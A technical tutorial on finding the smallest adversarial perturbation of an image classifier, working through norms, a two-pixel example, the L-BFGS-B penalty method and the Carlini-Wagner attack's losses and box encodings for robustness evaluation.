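# Finding the smallest adversarial perturbation of an image classifier, and how gradient saturation defeats the search

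## The problem: the smallest change that changes the label

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often too slight for a person to see, that makes a classifier give the image a different label. The classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that sorts pictures into classes such as "whale" and "turtle". *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported such changes for deep networks, and researchers have since used their size to measure robustness. The smaller the change needed to alter the label, the more fragile the classifier is around that image.

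People need the size of the smallest perturbation to compare which models keep their labels under larger changes, and to test defences, which are training methods or added components whose designers claim they make small perturbations harmless. Nobody can calculate the smallest perturbation directly for a network of ordinary size, so they have to search for it. A search that misses small perturbations makes a fragile model look robust.

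### Pixels, logits and gradients

A greyscale picture of h by w pixels is a list of hw numbers, with 0 for black and 1 for full brightness. A colour picture has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so its list is three times as long. Either list is a vector x, a point in a space with one dimension per number. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test set, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each digit is a point in 784 dimensions. The valid pictures are the points in the box where every coordinate is between 0 and 1.

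From x the network computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, Z(x). A last function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities F(x) that sum to 1:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because the softmax keeps the order of the scores. The label therefore depends only on differences between logits. The useful difference is the margin, which is the logit of the current class minus the logit of a competing class. The label changes when the margin against any competitor falls below zero.

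Training uses a loss, a number that is small when the network does well. The usual one is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a chosen class y. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, write it in a form that shows its dependence on the margins:

−log F(x)_y = log(1 + Σ exp(Z(x)ₖ − Z(x)_y)), with the sum over all classes k other than y

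Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss, while an attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. The attack mainly uses the gradient of a loss or a margin with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which that quantity changes as each pixel gets brighter. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, which requires the architecture and the weights. An attacker who has both has white-box access, while a black-box attacker can only submit pictures and read the outputs. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, assume white-box access and call the assumption conservative and realistic, since an attacker without it can train a substitute model, find perturbations on that model, and use them against the original network.

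A classifier small enough to solve by hand will serve as the running example. Its pictures have two pixels, it has two classes, and the margin of the current class over the other is

m = 6.1 − 3x₁ − 4x₂

For the picture x = (0.5, 0.9), the margin is 6.1 − 1.5 − 3.6 = 1. The softmax probability of the current class is about 0.73, and the cross-entropy for that class is about 0.31. The gradient of the margin is (−3, −4) everywhere, so brightening either pixel lowers the margin, and brightening the second lowers it faster.

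### How large is a change?

Write δ for the perturbation, so that the changed picture is x + δ. Four measures of its size, or norms, are in common use:

- L0 counts the pixels that change, however much each one changes.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel.

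Sizes in different norms are not comparable. If every pixel of an MNIST digit shifts by 0.1, the L-infinity size is 0.1, the L2 size is 2.8 and the L1 size is 78.4. Turning a single pixel from black to white has size 1 in all four norms (L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity). The choice of norm also affects which pixels change. Hein and Andriushchenko note that small L-infinity perturbations change all the pixels a little, while L1 favours large changes to a few. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance perfectly measures how similar images look to a person, and they use three of the four because earlier work did.

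### The formal problem

The search for the smallest perturbation is now an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ
subject to label(x + δ) ≠ label(x)
and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i

Here p specifies the norm, and the last line is the box constraint. If the network already mislabels x, evaluators count the smallest change as zero.

This version is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. A targeted attack replaces the second line with label(x + δ) = t, where t is one chosen wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues first posed the problem this way. The smallest untargeted change is the smallest of all the targeted ones, so one could in principle find it by running a targeted attack on every wrong label and keeping the best result. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so this would take 999 searches per picture. Carlini and Wagner instead sampled 100 target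 labels for ImageNet.

An attack that tries to solve this problem is called a minimum-norm attack. A fixed-budget attack instead sets a size ε in advance and looks for any perturbation within it that changes the label, usually by maximizing the loss subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) treats the two as different ways to balance the size of the change against the network's confidence in the wrong label. High confidence in the wrong label takes a larger change, while the smallest change ends at the boundary between two labels, where the network scores the two almost equally.

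The fixed-budget question is often easier, but its answer holds for only one ε. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each picture, and those distances give the share of pictures that survive at every budget. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, give this as a main reason for preferring minimum-norm attacks, since a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each threshold. Model comparisons are less reliable when evaluators test only one threshold. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, moved ε away from the reference value of RobustBench, a widely used leaderboard of robust models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the L2 ranking.

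### Solving the two-pixel example

The points where m = 0 form a straight line, and if we ignore the box, the shortest path to it is perpendicular. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general formula for a linear classifier, in which the L2 distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the length of its gradient. Here the gradient (−3, −4) has length 5, so the distance is 1/5 = 0.2 and the perturbation is (0.12, 0.16).

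That gives (0.62, 1.06), which makes pixel 2 brighter than white. Clipping pixel 2 back to 1 leaves a margin of 6.1 − 1.86 − 4 = 0.24, which is still positive, so the label has not changed. Clipping undid part of the change the solution needed in pixel 2, and pixel 1 was not changed further to make up for it.

The exact solution takes the box into account from the start. Hein and Andriushchenko prove that, for L2, each pixel changes in proportion to its gradient until it reaches its limit, and the remaining pixels keep changing until the margin is zero. Pixel 2 can change by only 0.1, which lowers the margin by 0.4. The other 0.6 must come from pixel 1, which lowers the margin by 3 per unit of change and so has to change by 0.2. The answer is δ = (0.2, 0.1), of size √0.05 ≈ 0.224, about 12% more than without the box. For an image with d pixel values, the calculation takes no longer, in order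 of magnitude, than sorting d numbers.

The changed picture (0.7, 1) has a margin of zero, so it lies on the boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko count such a tie as a changed label. In practice the picture should cross the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. In the example that would push pixel 2 out of the box again, so the extra change has to come from pixel 1.

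Each norm has its own answer:

| Norm | Smallest change, no box | Size | Smallest change inside the box | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | (0, 0.25) or (0.333, 0) | 1 | (0.333, 0) | 1 |
| L1 | (0, 0.25) | 0.25 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 |
| L2 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.224 |
| L-infinity | (0.143, 0.143) | 0.143 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 |

Inside the box, L1, L2 and L-infinity all lead to the same point, because pixel 2 reaches its limit in each case. That is a coincidence of this small example. The box can also leave the problem with no solution. If the formula for m had 8 in place of 6.1, the margin would be at least 1 for every legal picture, so no legal perturbation could change the label.

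### Why real networks are harder

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Finding the nearest point of a convex set is comparatively easy, because a point that no small step can improve on is the nearest one. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) point out that the set of images the classifier labels differently from the original is not convex, even when the classifier is linear.

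The label stays the same wherever the current class scores higher than every other class. For a linear classifier, each of these conditions divides the input space along a flat boundary, so the region where they all hold is convex. An attack needs a point outside that region, and the outside of a convex region is generally not convex. With only two classes, however, there is a single boundary and both sides of it are convex, which is why the example was so easy.

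Suppose the example had a third class, and the current class led it by a margin of 2x₁ − 0.5. Darkening pixel 1 by 0.25 would then change the label to the third class, just as (0.2, 0.1) changes it to the second. The midpoint of these two perturbations, (−0.025, 0.05), gives the picture (0.475, 0.95). There the current class still leads the second by 0.875 and the third by 0.45, so the label doesn't change. A search that headed for the third class would stop at a distance of 0.25, and no small step from there would lead it to the smaller perturbation, at a distance of 0.224.

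For linear classifiers this is manageable. Both Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and Hein and Andriushchenko solve a separate convex problem for each competing class and keep the smallest result. This approach does not work for deep networks, because the boundary with each competing class is itself irregular. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) considers networks built from ReLUs, common units that output max(0, y) for an input y. Checking whether such a network keeps its label within a given distance of an image is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. The paper also proves that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the smallest L1 change, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons that factor is about 9. These are worst-case results, and a typical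 photograph may be much easier.

### Every perturbation found is an upper bound

If an attack finds a perturbation of size 0.3 that changes the label, this shows only that the smallest one is at most 0.3. The minimum might be 0.29 or 0.03. Ruling out the smaller value requires a certified lower bound above 0.03, which is a proof that no perturbation smaller than the bound changes the label.

A search that finds no adversarial example gives no bound on the size of the smallest perturbation. In the two-pixel example, clipping the perpendicular step left the label unchanged, although a perturbation of size 0.224 would have changed it. Someone who stopped there might have reported that the classifier was robust. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) explains that an attack may fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak, while a claim of robustness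 covers all possible attacks, including untried ones.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how loose the bounds are in practice on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, small enough for an exact solver. They took ten digits with nine wrong target labels each, ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, and then used the solver to search for smaller changes. For L-infinity, the solver finished in 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the attack's changes averaged 0.042 and the proven minimum averaged 0.038. The averages are close, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the change the attack found, because the attack had settled in a local minimum. The experiment does not guarantee that the gap stays this small on a network thousands of times larger.

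A weak attack can even reverse which of two networks looks more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, with their iterative method and with a cruder one that takes a single gradient step. GoogLeNet looked more robust under the single-step method, with an average perturbation of 4.7% of the picture's L2 length, against 3.5% for CaffeNet. The iterative method found far smaller perturbations, 0.27% for CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet, which made CaffeNet look more robust. The two measurements aren't quite comparable, because the single-step method used one step size for all the pictures, chosen to fool the network on 90% of them.

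The record is worse for claimed defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) said that most papers proposing defences are quickly shown to be incorrect, and it set out guidelines for testing. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) counted 13 defences published after those guidelines whose reported robustness was again too high. The problem continued after standard attack suites became available. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that many evaluators run by default, succeeded on 52% of pictures from CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. An attack adapted to that defence succeeded on more than 85%. At least two thirds of the pictures that survived AutoAttack therefore had an adversarial perturbation that it failed to find.

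## The first method: a penalty and a box-constrained solver

The condition label(x + δ) = t is hard for an optimiser to use. The label stays constant across a whole region and then jumps at the boundary, so it gives no gradient to follow. Szegedy and colleagues dropped the condition and added a loss for the target class t to the quantity they minimised. With cross-entropy, this term falls smoothly as the network gives t more probability. With r for the perturbation, they solved

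minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, t)
subject to 0 ≤ xᵢ + rᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i

This is a penalty method. Pictures without the target label are now allowed, but they have a high loss. The box remains a true constraint because a solver can easily enforce limits on single pixels exactly. The team solved the problem for different values of c using a box-constrained version of L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser.

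### Which way to turn the constant

The constant c sets how heavily the perturbation's size is weighted relative to the loss. Szegedy and colleagues say that they search for the "minimum c>0" at which the solution gets the target label. In their formula, however, c multiplies the size, so lowering c weakens the penalty on large changes. As c approaches zero, the solver changes the picture as far as the box allows if that raises the target's probability. The smallest change therefore comes from the largest c that still produces the target label. Their published perturbations are small, so the mistake is probably in the wording and not in the code.

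The mistake recurs in later papers. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, repeat both the formula and the instruction to find the minimum c. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, also put c on the norm and tell the reader to raise it until an adversarial example appears, which makes finding one less likely. Carlini and Wagner put c on the norm too, but they correctly look for the value that gives the smallest adversarial perturbation.

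Tabacof and Valle put the constant on the loss. The lowest value that works is then the best one, and c has this position in every formula from here on:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² − c · log F(x + δ)ₜ
subject to 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i

Anyone who copies a constant from a paper or a library has to check which term it multiplies. *Foolbox* (2017), a Python library of attacks, weights the squared norm, so its constant is the reciprocal of the one used here. The 2026 paper *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* also weights the L2 norm.

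In the two-pixel example, the cross-entropy for the target class is log(1 + exp(m)), where m = 6.1 − 3x₁ − 4x₂ is the margin. At the minimum, the derivative is zero for any pixel that has not reached its limit, which gives δ₁ = 1.5cp and δ₂ = 2cp, where p is the probability of the current class. Pixel 2 reaches its limit of 0.1 when c is about 0.084. For larger c, only pixel 1 can change further.

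On the boundary, m = 0 and p = 1/2, and pixel 1 has to change by 0.2. Solving 0.2 = 1.5 × c × 0.5 gives c = 0.267, and the label flips just above that value. At c = 1 the solution is (0.466, 0.1), of size 0.476, more than twice the true minimum of 0.224. The solver overshoots because the cross-entropy keeps falling after the label has changed, so it keeps enlarging the perturbation to make the classifier more confident in the new label. Carlini and Wagner later replaced the cross-entropy with losses that avoid this. Above c = 1.15 both pixels are white and the size is 0.51. If the constant multiplies the squared norm instead, every value below 0.87 gives the same all-white picture, so a literal search for the smallest constant would return the largest of these perturbations.

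### How L-BFGS-B handles the box

In *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*, Byrd, Lu and Nocedal describe L-BFGS-B, the solver Tabacof and Valle used. A gradient gives the slope at a point but not how far to move, which depends on the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. A full table of curvatures has one entry for every pair of pixel values. Each picture given to OverFeat, the ImageNet network Tabacof and Valle attacked, has 146,523 values, so the table would have about 21 billion entries.

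L-BFGS-B estimates the curvature from its own recent steps. For each of the last few steps, it stores the change in the picture and the change in the gradient as two lists of numbers. If the gradient changed a lot over a short step, the function curves sharply in that direction. Fifteen such pairs contain 4.4 million numbers for an OverFeat picture.

1. *Model.* The solver builds a quadratic approximation of the objective f around the current picture x, namely q(z) = f(x) + gᵀ(z − x) + ½(z − x)ᵀB(z − x). Here g is the gradient and B is the curvature estimate. The solver discards any stored pair that would spoil the upward curve of the model, so q always has a lowest point, even where f itself curves downwards.
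2. *Projected path.* From x the solver moves against the gradient. A pixel that reaches 0 or 1 stops there while the others continue, so the path bends each time a pixel stops. The solver follows it to the first point where q stops falling. Pixels that sit at a bound there keep that value for the rest of the iteration.
3. *Free pixels.* The solver minimises q over the remaining pixels as if they had no bounds. If the answer lies outside the box, the solver goes only part of the way towards it.
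4. *Line search.* Since q is only an approximation, the solver tests the proposed step on f and shortens it until f falls by enough.
5. *Update.* The solver computes the gradient at the new picture, stores the new pair and drops the oldest once its memory is full. It stops when no pixel can lower f to any useful extent without leaving the box.

The work per iteration is roughly proportional to the number of pixels, except for a sort in step 2. Byrd and colleagues tested the algorithm on problems with up to 2,000 variables, so the OverFeat problem is about seventy times larger than their largest.

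In the two-pixel example with c = 1, the solver gets close to the minimum in two iterations. At the original picture the objective is 1.31 and its gradient is about (−2.2, −2.9). The solver has no stored pairs yet, so it starts with B equal to the identity matrix. Along the projected path, pixel 2 turns white and stops, and pixel 1 continues until it is white too. With both pixels white the objective is 0.60, and the line search accepts the step.

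At the all-white picture, the gradient is (0.13, −0.96). Brightening pixel 2 would still lower the objective, but it is already at the upper limit of the box, so L-BFGS-B holds it fixed. Pixel 1 is now too bright. Using the curvature estimated from the single stored pair, L-BFGS-B darkens it by about 0.03, which leaves δ₁ at 0.47, close to the exact value of 0.466. Unlike plain clipping, L-BFGS-B keeps adjusting pixel 1 after pixel 2 has reached its limit.

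### Searching for the constant

L-BFGS-B solves the problem for one c, and an outer loop has to find the right c. Tabacof and Valle's loop starts from a small value and doubles it until the solution has the target label. This c becomes the upper value of a search whose lower value is c = 0, which always fails because the best perturbation is then zero. The loop repeatedly tries the midpoint between the two values. If the midpoint works, it becomes the new upper value and the loop saves its perturbation; otherwise, it becomes the new lower value. The loop ends when the gap is smaller than the starting value of c.

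Each solve starts from the previous solve's perturbation. This warm start saves time because nearby values of c usually have similar solutions. Tabacof and Valle stored 15 pairs and allowed at most 150 iterations per solve.

With a starting number of 0.01, the search on the two-pixel example runs like this:

| Phase | c | Margin at the solution | Size | Label changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.035 | no |
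| | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.066 | no |
| | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.120 | no |
| | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.166 | no |
| | 0.32 | −0.09 | 0.250 | yes |
| Bisection | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.166 | no |
| | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.210 | no |
| | 0.28 | −0.02 | 0.230 | yes |
| | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.220 | no |
| | 0.27 | −0.006 | 0.225 | yes |
| | 0.265 | 0.003 | 0.223 | no |

The search returns the perturbation for c = 0.27, whose size is less than 1% above the minimum. One solve was unnecessary because the first midpoint, 0.16, had already failed during doubling. Using the last failed value of c as the lower value would have avoided the repeat.

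Eleven solves of up to 150 iterations each can take 1,650 iterations for one picture and one target, and every iteration needs at least one forward and one backward pass through the network. Using the same c for all pictures would reduce this computation but bias the measurement, because the best value varies. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) plots the constants that Carlini and Wagner's attack settled on for MNIST, and shows that their distribution differs for models trained on adversarial examples, which often need a higher constant. An attack with a constant tuned on an ordinary model could therefore fail on an adversarially trained model and make it look more robust than it is.

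Bisection also relies on every larger c working once one c works. This holds in the two-pixel example, but on a deep network the solver may stop in a different local minimum at each c, so a larger c can fail where a smaller one succeeded. The loop still ends at a value that works, but it may miss a lower one. Foolbox also offers a second solver, SLSQP, which accepts non-linear constraints and so needs neither the weight c nor the outer loop.

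### Is the method exact when the loss is convex?

Szegedy and colleagues write that their method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, and Akhtar and Mian repeat the claim. A function is convex if the line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A linear classifier's cross-entropy is a convex function of the image, but a deep network's generally isn't.

Part of the claim holds without convexity. If δ* is the true minimum for some c, it is the smallest perturbation that achieves a loss that low, because a smaller one with an equally low loss would have a lower total. With convexity, any local minimum is also global, so the solver cannot get stuck at a worse one. If the norm is also squared, the solution moves continuously as c rises, so the search can stop at the boundary instead of jumping past it.

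This is enough with two classes, because the classifier picks the target when the target's probability exceeds 1/2, or equivalently when the loss falls below log 2, about 0.69. The smallest change that achieves this loss is therefore the smallest that flips the label, and the search above approaches it at (0.2, 0.1).

With three classes the claim fails. The target can win with any probability above 1/3, provided the other two have less, so the loss no longer determines the label. Take a picture (0.5, 0.5) and a linear classifier with these logits:

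- current class: 6 − 10x₂
- target class: 0
- third class: 4.8 − 10x₁

The scores of the current class, the target and the third class start at 1, 0 and −0.2. Brightening pixel 2 by 0.1 makes the first two scores equal, and no smaller change does so. But brightening pixel 1 also lowers the cross-entropy, because it takes probability away from the third class, which was already behind the target. The penalty method therefore brightens both pixels. At the lowest c that works, about 0.05, it returns (0.05, 0.1), of size 0.112, which is 12% larger than necessary. The loss is convex and the solver minimizes it correctly, so the excess comes from the loss itself, which can be lowered by a change that does not affect the label.

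This affects the original measurements for three of the MNIST classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues attacked, which were linear and had ten classes. Although their loss was convex, the distances found for them are upper bounds on the minimum, like all the others.

### What the first searches found

Szegedy and colleagues reported distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the square root of the average squared change. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so multiplying this by 28, the square root of 784, gives the L2 size. The table shows the average distortion at which each classifier got every training picture wrong, along with its errors on clean pictures and on pictures with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. Weight decay is a term added to the training loss to keep the weights small.

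| MNIST classifier | Training error, clean | Error with noise of 0.1 | Adversarial distortion for 100% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.062 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 10% | 10.1% | 0.10 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 21.2% | 18.3% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 0% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 0% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.57% | 0.8% | 0.086 |

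The L2 norms of these distortions range from about 1.6 to 3.9. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is larger than four of the six distortions, yet it keeps error rates within three percentage points of those on clean images. Even with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, 51% were still classified correctly. The distortions cause misclassification because of their direction, and random sampling almost never finds a direction that works. The classifier that needed the largest change was also the least accurate, so a large minimum distance does not by itself show that a model is good.

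AlexNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet, labelled 64 randomly chosen examples "ostrich" after an average distortion of 0.0065. If this is the same per-pixel measure on the same scale, it is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and a ninth of the smallest MNIST figure. But a photograph has many more pixels than an MNIST image, so the same change per pixel gives a larger total. For a picture of 150,000 values, 0.0065 per value is an L2 size of about 2.5, well inside the MNIST range. AlexNet looks far more fragile per pixel but about the same by L2 size, and neither comparison shows which classifier is more robust.

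The team also fed the pictures made for one network to the others. Pictures made for the 200-unit network fooled the 100-unit network 20.3% of the time, and the reverse rate was 6.6%. The changes computed for the linear classifier with the strongest weight decay were more than twice as large, and the resulting pictures fooled both networks nearly half the time.

Szegedy and colleagues also tested the effects of size and direction separately, using two networks of the same design trained on separate halves of the training data. Perturbations of about 0.06 made for one network fooled the other on 5.9% of the pictures. Scaled up to 0.1 in the same direction, they fooled it on 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. A minimum-norm search stops as soon as it crosses the boundary of the network it attacks, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further out. *A New Type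 of Adversarial Examples* (2025) still lists poor transfer between models as a weakness of attacks that optimise loss and distance together. This doesn't matter when measuring one network's smallest perturbation, but a tester who has to attack through a substitute model should use a perturbation larger than the minimum.

### Isolated points or regions?

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images might be extremely rare yet close to almost every test image, as the rational numbers are spread among the real numbers. If so, an adversarial image would be an isolated point that only an optimiser could reach, and the slightest perturbation would stop it from fooling the classifier. Tabacof and Valle tested this by randomly perturbing adversarial images.

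They made 125 adversarial images for each of three models: a linear classifier and a convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat on ImageNet. They added Gaussian noise to each adversarial image and its original, drawing 100 samples at every noise level, and recorded how often the label stayed the same. The noise variance ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial perturbation.

Noise had to be considerably stronger than the adversarial change before all the adversarial pictures lost their wrong label, especially on OverFeat, so they did not behave like isolated points. The original pictures were even more stable. The averages hide wide differences between pictures. On OverFeat, most pictures either kept their label in nearly all the samples or lost it in nearly all. Under weak noise, more of the linear classifier's adversarial pictures returned to the correct label than the convolutional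 network's, but under strong noise more of them stayed adversarial.

The experiment is good evidence against isolated points but weaker evidence about how deep the adversarial regions are, because random noise in a space of many dimensions moves a picture mostly parallel to any given boundary. In the 146,523 dimensions of an OverFeat picture, noise as long as the adversarial change typically moves the picture only about 1/383 of that length towards any given flat boundary. A picture barely across the boundary can therefore keep its wrong label under a lot of noise, even though a much smaller step straight back towards the original would restore the right one.

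## The Carlini-Wagner attack: choosing the loss, the box encoding and the constant

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty form of the first method and tested its parts separately. They compared seven losses, three ways of keeping pixels in the valid range and a range of values for the constant, then built their attack from the parts that worked best. Attack libraries still include it, often with far fewer iterations than the original.

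### Seven candidate losses

The starting point is a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the picture has the target label t. The problem becomes

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)
subject to 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i

Five of the candidates for f use the probabilities F, and the last two use the logits Z:

- f1 is the cross-entropy for the target, shifted by a constant.
- f2 is the highest probability among the other classes minus the target's probability, with negative values set to zero.
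- f3 passes the same difference u through the softplus, log(1 + exp(u)), a smooth version of that cut-off, and subtracts log 2.
- f4 is the amount by which the target's probability falls short of 0.5, or zero if it doesn't.
- f5 is a logarithm of the target's probability.
- f6 is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, with negative values set to zero.
- f7 is the softplus of that logit difference, minus log 2.

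The printed formulas for f1 and f5 cannot be right. In f1 the cross-entropy has a minus sign, so minimising it would make the target less likely. The formula for f5, −log(2F(x)ₜ − 2), takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. Dropping the "− 2" gives a loss that reaches zero when the target's probability is 1/2, but this loss differs from the cross-entropy only by a constant. It should therefore have performed exactly like f1, yet f5 did clearly better in the experiments. The code Carlini (2016) released in *l2_attack.py* contains only f6, so it doesn't show what the other formulas were.

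The attack uses f6, the margin loss. In the two-pixel example this is max(0, m), where m is the margin. The margin loss also fixes the three-class example, in which cross-entropy made the penalty method brighten an unnecessary pixel. The loss depends only on the strongest competitor, so that pixel does not affect it. For any c above 0.02, the minimum is the correct one, which changes only pixel 2, by 0.1.

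### The confidence parameter

The final version of the loss has one more setting, κ:

f(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

With κ = 0, the loss stops falling at the decision boundary. A positive κ keeps it falling until the target's logit leads every other by κ. In the two-pixel example, κ = 0.6 moves the solution from (0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.1). The perturbation's size rises from 0.224 to 0.412, and the target's probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.65. With κ = 1 no solution exists, because the target's logit leads by only 0.9 even for the all-white picture.

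Anyone measuring the smallest perturbation should therefore leave κ at zero. Larger values are useful when adversarial images made for one network are used to attack another. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the training data and made adversarial images for one of them. The share that also fooled the other rose linearly with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. This value is specific to those models, since κ is in units of logits and a network with larger logits needs a larger κ for the same effect.

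The attack has to receive logits for the same reason. The instructions in Carlini (2016), *nn robust attacks*, specify a model without the softmax. If the model ends with one, the code still runs without an error, but the margin loss becomes f2, which failed on more than half of the randomly chosen targets.

### Keeping pixels in the box

L-BFGS-B has built-in support for limits on each pixel, but the optimisers common in deep learning do not, so Carlini and Wagner considered three ways to enforce those limits.

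Projection takes an ordinary gradient step and then clips every pixel to the range from 0 to 1. Because this happens at every step, the other pixels can make up for what a clipped pixel loses, which the single clipped step in the first example could not do. Projection causes trouble for optimisers that use earlier steps, such as those with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous movement to the next one. If pixel 2 stays at white while momentum towards brighter values builds up, that momentum has to decay before the pixel can darken again.

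Clipping inside the objective lets the variables leave the box but evaluates the loss on the clipped picture, f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1)). Once a variable exceeds 1, small changes to it no longer affect the loss, so its gradient from the loss is zero even if a darker pixel would lower the loss. Only the distance term can then bring the variable back, and it can't do so if the code also measures distance on the clipped picture.

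The third way is a change of variables. The optimiser works on an unrestricted number wᵢ for each pixel, and the picture is

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a legal picture. Carlini and Wagner describe this as a smoothed form of clipping that avoids getting stuck at the extremes. The derivative shows that the problem doesn't disappear entirely. From tanh(w) = 2x′ − 1 it follows that

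dx′/dw = ½(1 − tanh²(w)) = 2x′(1 − x′)

The chain rule multiplies each pixel's gradient by this factor, which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel, 0.18 at x′ = 0.9 and 0.002 at x′ = 0.999. At x′ = 0 or 1, the factor is zero and w is infinite. The encoding therefore saturates for the darkest and brightest pixels, independently of the softmax.

Most pixels in an MNIST digit are black. To keep w finite, the released code shrinks the pixel values slightly before converting them, so a black pixel starts at w ≈ −7.6, where the gradient is multiplied by 5 × 10⁻⁷. Plain gradient descent would hardly move it. Adam, the optimiser Carlini and Wagner chose, divides each variable's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so a steady gradient moves w by about the learning rate per step, provided the gradient is above a tiny floor. At the code's learning rate of 0.01, a black pixel needs roughly 530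 steps to reach a brightness of 0.01. This delay matters little in a run of 10,000 steps, but after only 100 steps such pixels are still essentially black.

In the two-pixel example, the optimum has pixel 2 at exactly 1, which tanh can only approach. If pixel 2 stops at 0.999, pixel 1 has to change by 0.2013 instead of 0.2, and the total size of the perturbation grows by only 0.3%.

### What the comparison found

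Carlini and Wagner tried every loss with every box encoding on 1,000 random MNIST instances. Each attack used 20 steps of binary search over c, with 10,000 Adam iterations per step. The table gives the mean distortion for randomly chosen target labels, with the success rate in brackets. Each mean covers only successful attacks, so a loss that fails on the hard cases can have a misleadingly low mean.

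| Loss | tanh | Clipping in the objective | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1, cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| f2, probability difference | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f3, softplus of f2's difference | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f4, shortfall below 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| f5, log of probability | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
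| f6, margin loss | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| f7, softplus of margin | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The choice of loss matters far more than the box encoding. With the margin loss, clipping gives distortions 18% larger than the tanh encoding does, while projection does slightly better. The tanh encoding is reasonable, but the table doesn't show that it is the best.

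In the paper's table, cross-entropy succeeded every time, with a mean perturbation 25% larger than the margin loss produced. The losses f2, f3 and f4 failed on between a quarter and more than half of the random targets. These results don't support the paper's description of cross-entropy as the worst of the seven losses. An evaluator choosing between cross-entropy and f2 should use cross-entropy.

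Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor performance of some losses to the difficulty of choosing the constant c, which has to balance distance and loss along the whole path from the original image to the boundary. With f4, the gradient is about 2⁻²⁰ on average at the original image, where the network is confident, and about 1/2 at the nearest adversarial image. Only a c of around a million gets the search moving, but at the boundary that c is hundreds of thousands of times too large and overwhelms the distance term. Consistent with this explanation, they found an average c of 10⁶ for f4.

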